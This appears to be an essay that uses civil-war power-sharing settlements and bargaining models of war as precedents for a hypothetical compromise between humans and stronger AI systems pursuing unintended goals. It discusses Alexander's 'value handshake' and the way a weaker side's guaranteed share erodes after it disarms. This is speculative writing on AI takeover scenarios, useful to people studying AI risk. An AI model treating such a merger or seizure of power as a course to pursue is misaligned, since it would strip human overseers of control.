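# Civil-War Power-Sharing Settlements as Precedents for Compromise Between Unequal Powers

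## Power-sharing settlements and the question of a human share

A power-sharing settlement is an agreement that ends a civil war by guaranteeing each former enemy a part of the government, the army, the territory or the country's economic resources. Mozambique's ruling party, FRELIMO, and a rebel movement, RENAMO, signed one in 1992, ending a war that had begun in 1977 and in which more than a million people had died. FRELIMO held the cities and the government. RENAMO had its strongholds in the countryside, and its leaders understood that their army was their only real leverage. They agreed to dissolve it into a new national force in which RENAMO would fill half the posts at every level, even in the navy, where it had never had a role. FRELIMO kept the presidency and, with it, command of the new force.

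Bell, Gluckstein and colleagues (2018), in *Military Power-Sharing and Inclusion in Peace Processes*, give the merged army much of the credit for the two decades of peace that followed. They also report that RENAMO's men did not get the ranking positions their leaders had demanded and could not draw army pensions, which depended on contributions from government salaries that rebels had never earned. In 2013, amid charges of voter fraud and corruption, RENAMO began to remobilise, and fighting resumed on a smaller scale.

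RENAMO gave up its army in exchange for a promise, and the promise lost some of its value once the army was gone. Some writers on AI expect humans to face a similar trade. They imagine humans, or AI systems acting for them, reaching a settlement with stronger AI systems that have goals their makers never intended. The two sides would then merge into one order in which each keeps a share. Nobody has tried this. Civil wars provide the closest large set of examples of unequal enemies who made a bargain and then had to live under one government, so it is worth asking what happened to the weaker side.

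### How civil wars end

A civil war can end in victory, in a settlement, or without a resolution. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program sorts endings into six codes, one of which, "low activity", covers conflicts that fall below 25 battle deaths a year. Joakim Kreutz counted 357 endings between 1946 and 2012 in *Civil War Outcomes and a Durable Peace*, a 2015 briefing paper for the German research institute IDOS. Of these, 124 were victories (35 percent), 42 were peace agreements (12 percent) and 45 were ceasefires. The largest group, 146 cases (41 percent), had no clear outcome because talks had failed, the rebels had turned on each other, or deaths had dropped below the threshold.

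Victories came after about six months of fighting, while the wars that ended in a peace agreement had lasted almost five years on average. Kreutz found only nine victories in wars of five years or more. A government that signs a settlement has therefore usually failed for years to destroy its enemy, which probably explains part of what that enemy gets. Peace lasted ten years after 61 percent of victories and 48 percent of peace agreements, but the agreements followed longer wars with more victims and more destruction, so the gap is weak evidence against settling.

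After the Cold War, fewer civil wars ended in victory and more ended in settlement. According to Howard and Stark's *How Civil Wars End*, victories fell from about 55 percent of endings in 1946 to 1989 to 18 percent in 1990 to 2001, when settlements, including ceasefires, made up 38 percent. From 2002 to 2013 settlements slipped to 32 percent and victories recovered to 22 percent. Howard and Stark attribute the shift to a change in what powerful states thought proper. The United States had spent decades trying to help its clients win outright, but when the Soviet collapse gave it the chance to do so, it pressed for negotiated deals instead, even where a deal put its opponents into the new government. After the attacks of September 2001 that pressure weakened, especially where one party was on the American list of terrorist organisations. If this explanation is right, a weaker side's chance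 of getting any share depended partly on outsiders and not only on its own military strength.

Power-sharing became more common as negotiated settlements did. Johnson, in *Power-sharing, conflict resolution, and the logic of pre-emptive defection*, counted 124 negotiated settlements between 1975 and 2015, only 15 of them before the end of the Cold War and more than 80 in the decade and a half after it. Few of the early settlements included power-sharing, but more than two-thirds of those since 1990 did. The proportion is higher in Jarstad and Nilsson's dataset of agreements signed from 1989 to 2004, built in *From Words to Deeds* (2008). *The Prevalence of Power-Sharing* (Jarstad 2009) reports that 70 of the 83 agreements in that dataset contained at least one pact to share political, military or territorial power.

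Other counts differ widely. Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie, two political scientists who count any institution that shares or divides power, found it in 37 of the 38 civil wars that ended by negotiation between 1945 and 1998. Sambanis (2020), in *Power-Sharing and Peace-Building*, reviews studies of post-war power-sharing whose totals run from 9 cases to 53. The lowest total comes from researchers who looked at whether the rebels got what they had fought for, regardless of what the parties had signed. Bell and colleagues found 193 military power-sharing provisions in 1,518 peace agreements, but their database includes every document of a peace process, even ceasefires and plans for talks. Researchers also disagree about single cases. Bell and colleagues see no political power-sharing in Mozambique, while Johnson lists the same agreement as lasting political power-sharing. Most negotiated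 endings after 1989 guaranteed somebody a share of power, but the counts differ too much to support a much more exact claim.

Settlements on this scale have since become scarce. Badanjak, Amaya-Panche and colleagues (2025), in *Peace Agreements in 2024*, recorded no comprehensive agreement for a whole conflict in 2023 or 2024, the first time this had happened two years in a row. Their research programme recorded 63 new agreements of all sorts for 2025, and PeaceRep's *New data reports highlight the changing nature of peacemaking* describes recent agreements as shorter and less ambitious. Yet Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, counted 65 active conflicts in 2025, the most since 1946. The evidence on power-sharing thus comes mainly from one period, when outside powers often pushed for it, and it may be a poor guide to bargains without outside supervision.

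### What the parties share

Researchers usually distinguish four kinds of power-sharing.

- **Political** power-sharing guarantees former enemies a place in central government. Jarstad's test is whether the agreement promises the combatants seats at cabinet level or above, or a fixed quota in one of the main branches of government. Fontana, Kartsonaki and colleagues (2020), in *The dataset of political agreements in internal conflicts (PAIC)*, give the example of Lebanon's Taif Agreement of 1989, which split 108 seats in parliament equally between Christians and Muslims.
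- **Military** power-sharing means joint command, merged forces, or quotas for former fighters or ethnic groups in the army and police. Mozambique's half-and-half army is an example.
- **Territorial** power-sharing gives a group its own region to run. Sudan's peace agreement of 2005 provided for regional autonomy, and South Sudan became independent in 2011.
- **Economic** power-sharing covers money and natural resources. Bell (2018), in a report on this kind, describes joint bodies for economic management with reserved places on them, and warns that the income can pay for a return to war. The same Sudanese agreement, according to Inkstick's *Behind the Fanfare, Trump's Peace Deals Are Built to Fail*, also distributed the country's wealth.

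Of the 70 agreements with a pact in Jarstad and Nilsson's data, 46 had only one kind (20 territorial, 17 political, 9 military) and 24 had two or three. Sambanis prefers a coarser division that cuts across these kinds. Inclusive power-sharing gives every group a part in common decisions, while dispersive power-sharing gives each group a sphere in which it decides alone.

The parties to a settlement may not end up sharing power as they agreed to. In *Power Sharing and Power Relations After Civil War*, Hartzell and Mehler (2019) distinguish *potestas*, the formal right to give orders, from *potentia*, control of the means of power, and think the second probably matters more after a war. They also observe that a ruler can happily hand out shared offices as long as everyone understands that they are delegated from the top. Such a share looks like power, but the ruler can take it back. *Erosion*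 is the loss of a side's guaranteed share through non-payment, amendment, capture or expiry, without a return to war. The missing pensions in Mozambique are a small example.

Power-sharing is often designed to expire. *Transitional power-sharing* ends with the first post-war election or on a fixed date. Under the Congolese settlement of 2003, the leaders of rival armed groups divided a presidency and four vice-presidencies, and the arrangement lapsed with the elections of 2006. *Constitutional power-sharing* consists of quotas, vetoes or reserved posts that outlast the transition and do not depend on winning elections, such as the presidency that rotates among the islands of Comoros. Jarstad finds the transitional type far more common. The constitutional type also has a drawback. Bell (2018) notes in *Political Power-sharing and Inclusion* that arrangements that reduce violence often have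 trouble evolving into a system in which power changes hands peacefully.

Most thinking about the lasting type goes back to the political scientist Arend Lijphart, who in 1968 coined the term *consociational democracy* for a way of governing divided societies; the Netherlands was his first case. It has four features:

1. a grand coalition, in which all the rival groups sit in government;
2. autonomy for each group in matters that are not of common concern;
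3. proportionality in political representation, civil service posts and public funds;
4. a mutual veto.

Lijphart argued that majority rule works only where majorities shift. If people vote by ethnic group, a minority party has no prospect of ever governing, and its supporters have little reason to accept the result. Proportionality alone does not solve this, because the others can still outvote a group with 15 percent of the seats. A veto therefore matters a great deal to a weaker side. Burundi went further by giving its Tutsi minority more seats than its share of the population warranted and requiring a two-thirds majority in parliament for major laws. Donald Horowitz and other critics of Lijphart would rather design elections so that politicians need votes from outside their own group. According to Jarstad, both camps agree that divided societies need some form of joint rule.

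### The value handshake

Writers on AI have proposed a more thorough merger than any of these. In a *value handshake*, two AI systems that might otherwise fight replace themselves with one successor, which pursues both sets of goals in proportion to their strength. The essayist Scott Alexander illustrated the idea in *The Hour I First Believed*. Humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks, and the two systems meet. A war would waste resources and might leave the winner too weak to face a third party, and the loser might do something catastrophic as it was being defeated. Both systems are superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human, so they may be able to work out in advance who would win. Suppose both know that the paperclip system has a 60 percent chance of winning.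 They can rewrite themselves into an agreed successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix.

Alexander compares the merger with an ordinary peace treaty that gives each side half the universe. The merger's advantages are that the resulting system can put every resource to its best use without trade and can present a united front to a third party. In Sambanis's terms, the treaty is dispersive, while the merger is inclusive power-sharing taken to its limit, since no separate parties remain. Alexander makes two strong assumptions, that the systems trust each other and that they agree on the odds.

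Some writers hope for roughly the same bargain, with human interests in place of the thumbtacks and a share far below 40 percent. A *merged order* is a single AI system, or an enforcer that several systems build together, that governs by terms its makers agreed on. The *human share* is the part of its resources, or the weight in its goals, that serves human interests.

A compromise between humans and a stronger power would resemble a civil-war settlement, with humans in the rebels' position. In such a settlement, two enemies of unequal strength agree on one future government, and the weaker one gives up its independent power to get there. Johnson points out that this last step is lopsided, because the government stands its troops down but never fully demobilises, while the rebels lose some of their ability to hurt the government with each step of disarmament.

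One obvious difference is that RENAMO's share depended on the later conduct of people who could change their minds, whereas a handshake that worked as Alexander describes would write the share into the successor's goals, so that the party holding power would want to honor it. The parallel is therefore a hypothesis, and testing it means asking three questions: what determines the size of a side's share, what preserves the share after its holder has disarmed, and which findings would still hold if one party were an AI.

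According to Alexander, strength sets each side's share. *Battlefield strength* is a side's chance of winning if the fighting goes on. Researchers usually estimate it from troops, arms and territory held. *War value* is what a side expects to get by fighting on, after costs. Rebels with a 40 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100, at a cost of 10, have a war value of 30, and they should refuse any settlement worth less. Whether real settlements match strength this closely is an empirical question.

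A bargain can fail because one side will later be able, and tempted, to break its promise. This is the *commitment problem*. A *guarantee* is any term or arrangement meant to protect a side's share after it has given up the means to fight. Some guarantees rely on a *third-party guarantor*, an outside power that polices the settlement and can punish whoever breaks it. Outsiders often have a smaller role, such as chairing a joint commission. In Mozambique, the two parties at first took turns chairing the commission that built the new army, and each saved its big decisions for its own turn, until a UN representative took the chair. A *self-enforcing settlement* needs no outsider, because each side would still lose by breaking it. Sambanis regards the outbreak of a civil war as a sign that the parties could not find a self-enforcing bargain on their own.

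A finding about civil wars should apply to an AI merger only if its cause is also present there. Johnson traces much of the rebels' fear to elections, which they expect to lose to a government that controls the state's money and offices. An AI merger might not involve elections, in which case that cause would be absent. Disarmament would still be a cause of fear, and it might be harder to reverse than RENAMO's was, since RENAMO could still find men and weapons twenty-one years later.

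## Bargaining models of how large a share the weaker side gets

In Alexander's value handshake, a system with a 40 percent chance of winning gets 40 percent of the successor's goals. When economists and political scientists model war as bargaining, strength sets only a range of shares that both sides would accept, and the weaker side can end up with more or less than its chance of victory.

### War as a costly lottery

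Much of this work builds on James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon asked why states go to war when both sides would do better to agree on a division beforehand and keep what the fighting would destroy. Researchers now apply the same reasoning to governments and rebels.

Suppose two sides dispute a prize of size 1, which they can divide in any proportion. The weaker side would win a war with probability *p*, and the winner takes the whole prize. Fighting reduces the weaker side's payoff by *c* and the stronger side's by *d*, whoever wins.

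1. The weaker side's war value, the least it will accept, is *p* − *c*.
2. The stronger side's war value is 1 − *p* − *d*.
3. If the weaker side gets a share *x*, the stronger side keeps 1 − *x*. It prefers this to war as long as 1 − *x* is more than 1 − *p* − *d*, which means that *x* must be less than *p* + *d*.
4. Both sides therefore prefer a settlement to war whenever the weaker side's share lies between *p* − *c* and *p* + *d*.

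The width of this range is *c* + *d*, exactly what a war would waste. Since war always costs something, the range always exists.

In a simple example, the weaker side has a 30 percent chance of winning a war, and its losses from fighting would equal 0.10 of the prize, compared with 0.05 for the stronger side. The weaker side needs at least 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 of the prize, and the stronger side will concede up to 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35. If they evenly split the 0.15 saved by avoiding war, the weaker side gets 0.20 + 0.075 = 0.275.

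The even split of the gain is an extra assumption, though a common one. John Nash derived it in 1950 from a short list of conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet, and Ariel Rubinstein derived it in 1982 from a game in which two players take turns making offers. Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020) gets the same result from a simpler game, in which each player decides how tough to be and more toughness always raises the risk that the talks collapse. Even with an even split of the gain, the weaker side gets only 0.275 of the prize, because its poor prospects in war set its starting point.

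If the two sides split the gain from avoiding war evenly, the weaker side's share is *p* + (*d* − *c*)/2, where *p* is its chance of victory, *c* is its cost of war and *d* is the stronger side's cost. This share equals the weaker side's chance of victory only if war would cost both sides the same, so Alexander's 60-40 mix is the even split for two systems with equal amounts to lose.

Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of winning. The same casualties count for less when the prize is larger, so the bargaining range narrows around *p*. Battlefield strength should therefore determine the share more closely when both sides badly want what they are fighting over than when neither values it much.

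### What moves the share

Changing one feature of the example at a time shows how the weaker side's share responds.

| Case | Weaker side's cost | Stronger side's cost | Range | Weaker side's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.275 |
| Weaker side has more to lose in war | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 to 0.35 | 0.225 |
| Weaker side is less patient | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 to 0.35 | about 0.25 |
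| Weaker side can do great damage | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 to 0.55 | 0.375 |
| Doing that damage also raises its own cost | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 to 0.55 | 0.325 |

A side may fear war because it would suffer more, as in the table, or because it dislikes gambling with everything it has. Fearon shows that a dislike of risk widens the range even if neither side would suffer from the fighting. Suppose each side values a share at its square root, so a quarter of the prize is worth half as much to it as the whole. War gives the weaker side a 0.3 chance of everything, which it values the same as a certain share of 0.09, since the square root of 0.09 is 0.3. The stronger side would likewise settle for 0.49, so the range runs from 0.09 to 0.51. If only the weaker side disliked risk, the range would run from 0.09 to 0.30, and no settlement in it would give the weaker side more than its chance of victory.

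Rasmusen also finds that the more risk-averse player gets the smaller share. This is the usual result, but it does not hold in every model. In Osborne's model of contests where each player waits for the other to give in, a player can lose when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. A player may even want to look more timid than it is.

In Rubinstein's game, impatience reduces a player's share because a player who rejects an offer has to wait a round before making its own. Each proposer therefore offers just enough that the other side gains nothing by waiting. Suppose a round's delay reduces the value of whatever the weaker side would get by 10 percent, and of whatever the stronger side would get by 5 percent. The weaker side then receives about a third of the 0.15 gain, a little more if it makes the first offer and a little less if it does not. A rebel leader who cannot pay his fighters next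 month is impatient, and a government with a steady income from taxes or oil can exploit that.

Damage is the only factor here that raises the weaker side's share above its chance of victory, because the stronger side will concede more to avoid a war that would hurt it more. *The Power to Hurt* (2003) separates a side's ability to inflict harm from its ability to bear it, and points out that hurting an enemy also burdens the side doing it. During the Vietnam War, the Johnson administration ruled out bombing irrigation works in North Vietnam, which might have hurt Hanoi badly, because it feared drawing China into the war. When the last row of the table allows for this burden, the weaker side loses some of its advantage but still gets more than 0.30.

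The formula overstates the share of a very weak side, however. Suppose a side has a 5 percent chance of winning, and war would cost it 0.10 and its opponent 0.25. An even split of the gain from avoiding war gives it 0.125. But its war value is −0.05, so it would rather accept nothing than fight, and an opponent who knows this can offer nothing. Its power to destroy helps only if it can commit itself to fighting. The economist Thomas Schelling saw bargaining as a struggle to convince the other side that one is committed, for example by burning a bridge behind one's own army. Without such a commitment, the power to do damage adds most to the share of a side that already has a fair chance of winning.

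### When office and force diverge

In Fearon's model, the two sides can choose any division. Actual countries have constitutions, electoral laws and habits that change slowly, and a group may hold a much smaller share of offices than it could win by fighting. *A Theory of Power Wars* (Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari, 2020) models this gap by giving each side two kinds of power. Military power is the side's chance of winning a war, *p* as before, and political power, *s*, is the share of resources that existing institutions allot to it in peacetime.

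A group that keeps the peace lives on *s*. A group that fights expects *p* minus its cost *c*. It therefore gains by rebelling when

*c* < *p* − *s*.

The difference *p* − *s* is the mismatch between a side's military strength and its share of political power. *Power Mismatch and Civil Conflict* (Morelli, Ogliari and Hong, 2023) applies the condition to ethnic groups and governments and multiplies the mismatch by the size of the prize, so a richer state is more worth fighting over.

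A group that has a 40 percent chance of winning a war but holds 10 percent of the government has a mismatch of 0.30 between its strength and its share. It will rebel if war would cost it less than 0.30 of the prize. If its share rises to 30 percent, it will rebel only if war would cost it less than 0.10. Herrera and colleagues assume the cost of war is equally likely to be anything from zero to the whole prize, so the probability of war equals the mismatch and, in this example, falls from 30 percent to 10 percent. Morelli and colleagues argue that if the sides instead act on a rough expectation of what war will cost, a small mismatch does no harm and the danger rises once the mismatch exceeds that cost. A settlement would then not need to match shares to strength exactly.

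In this model, unequal power does not lead to war as long as each side's share of offices matches its share of military force. A group with a tenth of the force and a tenth of the offices has nothing to gain from war, and neither does the government it faces, just as when two groups each have half of both. Laboratory evidence partly supports this. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017) had players of unequal fighting strength bargain under the threat of conflict, and the shares they agreed on reflected their strengths. When players made their own demands, however, conflict became more likely as their strengths became more unequal, whereas the balance of strength did not affect the likelihood of conflict when an outside mediator proposed the division. Unequal sides may know roughly what division would match their strengths and still fail to reach it on their own.

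Herrera and colleagues use Yemen as an example. The Houthis, a movement long excluded politically and economically, grew much stronger when army units loyal to former president Ali Abdullah Saleh joined them, and they went to war in 2014. The government also faced southern separatists, who grew stronger with help from the United Arab Emirates. The government could not raise one group's share without angering the other.

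The same logic applies to a group whose share of office exceeds its military strength. The government would win a war with probability 1 − *p* but keeps only 1 − *s* in peace, so it gains from repression when its own cost of fighting, *d*, is less than *s* − *p*. If a group has a 10 percent chance of winning and 35 percent of the cabinet, the government has a reason to attack whenever war would cost it less than a quarter of the prize. Morelli and colleagues regard such cases as rare, but a settlement can create one when rebels win a generous share and then disarm, because they lose military strength while keeping their offices.

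A larger share can even leave a weak side worse off. In the model of Herrera and colleagues, an over-represented side benefits from extra office only until its political share exceeds its military share by a third of the prize. Beyond that point, the added risk of a war it would probably lose outweighs the added income. For a side with a tenth of the force, the best share would be about 43 percent. The exact figure depends on how the model assigns the cost of war, but a similar limit should exist wherever a stronger neighbour can take back by force what it has conceded.

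In a second version of their model, Herrera and colleagues test whether the sides can bargain the mismatch away. Political power is now the chance of making the first offer, and a side can reject an offer and try to impose a settlement by force, an option that Powell (1996), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, had added to Rubinstein's game. Whoever makes the offer gives the other side exactly what it would expect to get from war and keeps the rest. If the weaker side has a chance *p* of winning and a share *s* of political power, and war costs each side *c*, its expected share is *p* + (2*s* − 1)*c*. With *p* = 0.30 and *c* = 0.10, it can expect 0.24 if it has a fifth of the political power and 0.36 if it has four fifths. Institutions thus move the share, but only between *p* − *c* and *p* + *c*. This holds for impatient sides. When the sides are very patient, another round of talks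 always beats fighting, so the threat of force has no effect and political power alone decides the split. War can still break out between impatient sides, because they cannot sign a binding contract about how each will use its power after an indecisive war.

### Objections to the models

All these calculations depend on *p*, which nobody knows in a civil war. Fearon gives the example of two players who are dividing 100 dollars and can each pay 20 dollars to fight for the whole sum. If both know that their chances are even, each values war at 30 dollars, and both prefer any division that gives each of them more than that. If each is certain of winning, each values war at 80 dollars, and no division can give both that much. In general, the range disappears when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 by a margin greater than the total cost of war, measured as a share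 of what is at stake.

Fearon argues that fully rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate of the odds. Lasting disagreement must then come from something only one side knows, such as its plans, its allies or its people's willingness to keep fighting. Each side has a reason to exaggerate these, so talking may not resolve the disagreement. Two superintelligent systems would therefore need a way to check each other's claims, as well as intelligence, to agree on the odds as Alexander assumes.

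*Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (Taylor 2024) studies a different problem, in which neither side hides anything but the rebels' strength may change after the government makes its offer. A little uncertainty raises the rebels' share. In the earlier example, a government that could dictate terms would offer 0.20. If the rebels' chance of winning might turn out to be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.35, the government has to offer 0.25 to be sure of peace, and it still does better than it would by risking war. Past a certain level of uncertainty, however, Taylor finds that the government stops offering enough to guarantee peace. It offers less as uncertainty grows and accepts a rising chance of war. Weak rebels then get very little, and strong ones fight. Poor information about strength can therefore raise or lower the weaker side's share.

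Some prizes are also hard to divide at any chosen point. If the only possible outcomes were nothing, half or everything, none would fall between 0.20 and 0.35, and the two sides in the example would fight. Fearon accepts that this can cause war but doubts that it often does, because sides can pay compensation, link one issue to another, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to allocate construction contracts. In his view, domestic politics rules out such solutions more often than the nature of the prize does. In 1870 France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and probably nobody considered having the two candidates alternate. Comoros has divided even its highest office by rotating the presidency, but an army cannot easily have two commanders in a crisis.

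The models also treat each side as one person. Fearon sets aside cases where leaders enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and civilians bear its costs, though he thinks such cases are very important in practice. In the example, a rebel leader who personally loses nothing by fighting would hold out for at least 0.30, while his followers would accept 0.20. Leaders can also settle for less than their followers want, as when a government buys off a few commanders with ministries. The rebels' share then looks larger on paper than it does to people in the villages they came from.

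Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2012), in *How Is Power Shared In Africa?*, found evidence that bears on this and on a further objection, that shares follow population rather than force. They traced the ethnicity of cabinet ministers in 15 African countries, most of them autocracies, from independence to 2004. For each extra percentage point of population, a group got about 0.77 of a point more of the cabinet. The leader's own group got a premium of about 11 points, which in a cabinet of 25 means the leader himself and not quite two extra ministers. The pattern also held for the most powerful ministries. The researchers warn that these posts went to each group's elite, and that ordinary members often benefited little.

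Francois and colleagues explain proportional cabinets by threats rather than by a norm of fair representation. In their model, a leader brings in enough groups to make a revolution by those left outside unlikely to succeed, and gives those inside enough to deter a coup. Each elite commands the support of its own people, so a larger group is a more dangerous enemy, and population predicts cabinet shares because it is a proxy for strength. Liberia was the exception, where seats followed force rather than population. Until a coup in 1980, descendants of freed American slaves, about 4 percent of the population, held around half the cabinet seats, with a large military and economic advantage and foreign support.

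Most of these cabinets did not come from peace settlements, and a settlement may divide power by population simply because both sides can count it. Dividing power this way can be dangerous. As Morelli and colleagues note, fair proportional elections might guarantee 30 percent of political power to a group with 30 percent of the voters, but if its chance of winning a war is far above or below 30 percent, its political power still won't match its military strength. They found that groups with a large mismatch were about 30 percent more likely to fight their government.

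Equal division may have a similar pull even when neither side cares about fairness. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei 2025) models two players who divide a new prize in every period. Each can commit to a demand, which slightly lowers their payoff, or stay flexible. Incompatible demands destroy that period's prize, and if both players stay flexible, they repeat the last division. Since every concession becomes a precedent, patient players can end up demanding exactly half in almost every period, whatever division they began with. But the players in the model can do equal harm, and neither can win a fight outright, so the model gives little reason to expect that a side with a 30 percent chance of victory would get half.

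## Models and laboratory experiments on why a guarantee loses its force

In most of the models above, two sides compare their strengths once and divide the prize. A civil-war settlement changes those strengths, because the rebels have to disarm to collect their share. The government then faces a weaker opponent than the one it bargained with and has less reason to keep the agreement. Rebels who foresee this may refuse a settlement that would otherwise suit both sides.

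### The disarmament phase

The political scientist Barbara Walter based a theory of how civil wars end on this. States that make peace keep their armies. They can fortify a border, set up a buffer zone or cut off trade with a partner that cheats, and a surprise attack usually leaves them no worse off than before the treaty. Walter (1997) points out in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* that enemies in a civil war have none of these protections. They must hand over territory and disband or merge their forces while the country has no neutral police and no court that both sides trust. A group that signs and is then cheated can end up much worse off than if it had kept fighting.

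Walter concludes that talks often fail even when the two sides have settled the issues they were fighting over and both sincerely want peace. Each side knows what the other could gain by cheating, so it has little reason to trust even an honest promise, and small violations alarm it. Her book *Committing to Peace* (2002) describes designing credible guarantees as harder than agreeing on the issues themselves, and her data on civil wars since 1940 fit that view.

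The parties might try to make the transition safer by disarming in stages or by building new joint institutions first. Walter doubts that either would be enough. Even if disarmament is slow and reciprocal, a group eventually can no longer defend itself, and its opponent can wait until then to attack. A group may also reject a plan that is 95 percent safe if the other 5 percent means annihilation. Former fighters with old loyalties would run the new institutions and could turn them against the weaker side.

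A government can also regain strength for reasons unrelated to disarmament. Fearon (2004), in *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, models rebels who could accept regional autonomy but expect the government to take it back once its temporary weakness has passed. This helps to explain very long wars. After several years of fighting, both sides usually know each other's strength well, so misjudging the odds doesn't explain well why they continue. According to Fearon, settlement is hardest where members of a dominant ethnic group are moving onto a minority's land with state support, since everyone can see that the government will come under pressure to break an autonomy deal. It is also harder where rebels can fund continued fighting with opium, diamonds or coca.

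### The shifting-power inequality

A calculation shows how much strength the weaker side can lose before a settlement fails. Two sides divide a prize of size 1 in every period. The weaker side would win a war with chance *p* today and with chance *q* after it has disarmed. War costs it *c*, once, and the winner takes the prize in every period from then on. In the earlier model *d* stood for a cost, but here it is the discount factor, the weight a side puts on the next period compared with this one. If *d* is 0.9, a prize one period away counts for 90 percent of a prize today, and a prize of 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − *d*), or 10.

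1. If the weaker side fights today, it can expect *p*/(1 − *d*) − *c*. This is its war value now.
2. If it disarms and fights in the next period, it can expect *q*/(1 − *d*) − *c*. The stronger side then has no reason to offer more than this.
3. The most that the stronger side can hand over today is the whole of today's prize, which is 1.
4. The weaker side therefore prefers peace only if

1 + *d*(*q*/(1 − *d*) − *c*) ≥ *p*/(1 − *d*) − *c*.

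The left side is the best peace the weaker party can be offered, which is all of today's prize plus the discounted value of what it could still enforce tomorrow. The right side is what that party would get by fighting today.

With *d* = 0.9, *p* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.5, fighting today is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.5 = 3.5 to the weaker side, and peace is worth at most 0.55 + 9*q*. Peace is possible only if *q* stays above about 0.33. If disarmament cuts *q*, the weaker side's chance of winning a later war, to 0.1, peace is worth at most 1.45, and the weaker side would fight even if it were offered all of today's prize.

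If war would also cost the stronger side 0.5, both sides would gain from any arrangement that gave the weaker side between 0.35 and 0.45 of the prize in every period. But the stronger side has no reason to honour such an arrangement later. Once the weaker side's chance of winning has fallen to 0.1, war is worth 0.5 to it, and a steady 0.05 of the prize per period is enough to keep it from fighting. A side that disarmed on the promise of 0.35 could thus lose six-sevenths of its share without any fighting. In the model, this erosion need not restart the war, because by then the weaker side would gain nothing by fighting.

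Patience makes the problem worse, because a side that cares more about the future has more to lose from a promise that will not last. If *d* is 0.7, the war value today for the side in the example is only 0.83, so it would accept the whole of today's prize even if it expected nothing afterwards.

The inequality is a version of one in Fearon's 1995 article, where a state attacks a rising rival while it still can. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that the same mechanism lies behind several other models, including ones of coups and of long civil wars. Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the two sides save by not fighting. It allows for a more generous stronger side that is willing to give up everything except what it could secure by force. In the example, this lowers the least acceptable *q* from 0.33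 to about 0.23. Institutions that give the disarmed side a strong position in later bargaining would therefore help a little, but they could not make a settlement acceptable if it left that side with a chance of 0.1.

Powell also uses the idea to explain why two sides do not draw lots for a prize they cannot divide. The loser would not accept the result, much as arbitration is useless if the losing party can still go to court.

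### When losing means elimination

In the example above, a side that loses a war gets nothing. Fearon and Laitin (2008), in *Civil war termination*, add the danger that the winner will kill, imprison or permanently exclude the loser. Their model assumes that shared government breaks down at once and one side takes everything, with a probability equal to its share of the offices. They call this assumption stark, and Mozambique's two decades of peace show that it is too strong, but it makes clear which three promises the parties cannot credibly make. Neither side can promise not to seize full control once in government, a side that seizes control cannot promise to spare the other, and the loser, if spared, cannot promise not to return to war. Fearon and Laitin show that a stable deal would be possible if the parties could credibly make any one of these promises.

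When eliminating a defeated rival costs the winner little, the parties will try power-sharing only if

2 × (each side's cost of fighting per period) ≥ (chance of stalemate per period) × (the loser's penalty per period).

Suppose that elimination leaves the loser worse off by half a prize in every later period. If each period of war has a 90 percent chance of ending in stalemate, each side must be losing at least 0.225 of a prize per period before it will risk a shared government. If the chance of stalemate is 50 percent, 0.125 is enough. A higher chance of stalemate makes compromise less attractive because neither side is in a position to eliminate the other until the war ends. In this model the winner is brutal out of caution, even if it does not hate the loser.

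### How the proposed remedies change the sum

*Outside enforcement* adds a promise that does not depend on the weaker side's own strength. Suppose a guarantor promises to secure the weaker side 0.4 of the prize in every period, and the promise either holds permanently or collapses as soon as that side has disarmed. With the earlier numbers, the weaker side should accept if the chance that the promise holds is at least 84 percent. The required chance rises to 96 percent if a collapse would mean massacre, which the weaker side counts as a loss of 10, and if its members could expect to escape after an ordinary defeat. A plan that was 95 percent safe would then fail, as Walter suspected.

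In the example, a guarantor who leaves after a fixed time has to stay at least 19 periods if the weaker side never regains any strength. Walter expects a shorter stay to be enough, because the new government and army should by then protect both sides.

The guarantor's promise must also be credible. Walter thinks the guarantor needs a stake in the country, such as old colonial ties or investments, and enough force to punish either side. It should also show its resolve in advance, as Syria did by stationing troops in Lebanon and Britain did with a smaller force in Zimbabwe. The Anya Nya rebels in Sudan delayed signing the Addis Ababa agreement until Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia personally guaranteed their safety.

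Letting the weaker side *keep its arms* raises *q* directly. In the example, the weaker side can accept a settlement if it keeps at least a 0.33 chance of winning. But the stronger side faces the same inequality in reverse. Its chance of winning is now 0.6, and it will prefer to fight at once if the settlement lets the weaker side grow too strong. With equal costs of war, it will tolerate a rise in the weaker side's chance to 0.45 but no further. The parties therefore have to keep that chance between 0.33 and 0.45, which leaves little room for error when neither side can measure it exactly.

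*Staged disarmament* breaks one large fall in strength into several small ones. If the weaker side receives the whole prize in each period, its chance of winning can fall from 0.40 to 0.33, 0.25, 0.16, 0.06 and finally zero without giving it a reason to fight. The stronger side still gains compared with war. But the arrangement is a buyout, in which the weaker side collects everything it will ever get within about five periods. It also works only if the steps are small. Suppose strength drops suddenly at the point where a group can no longer defend itself, say from 0.25 straight to 0.10. Before that step, war is worth 2.0 to the weaker side and the best peace only 1.45, so it will refuse to take the step. This is the threshold that worries Walter.

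*Terms that penalize breach* reduce the stronger side's temptation to break the agreement. Measured in units of one period's whole prize, a steady share of 0.35 is worth 3.5 to the weaker side. After disarmament, the stronger side could cut that value to 0.5 and gain 3.0, so the penalty for breach must be at least 3.0.

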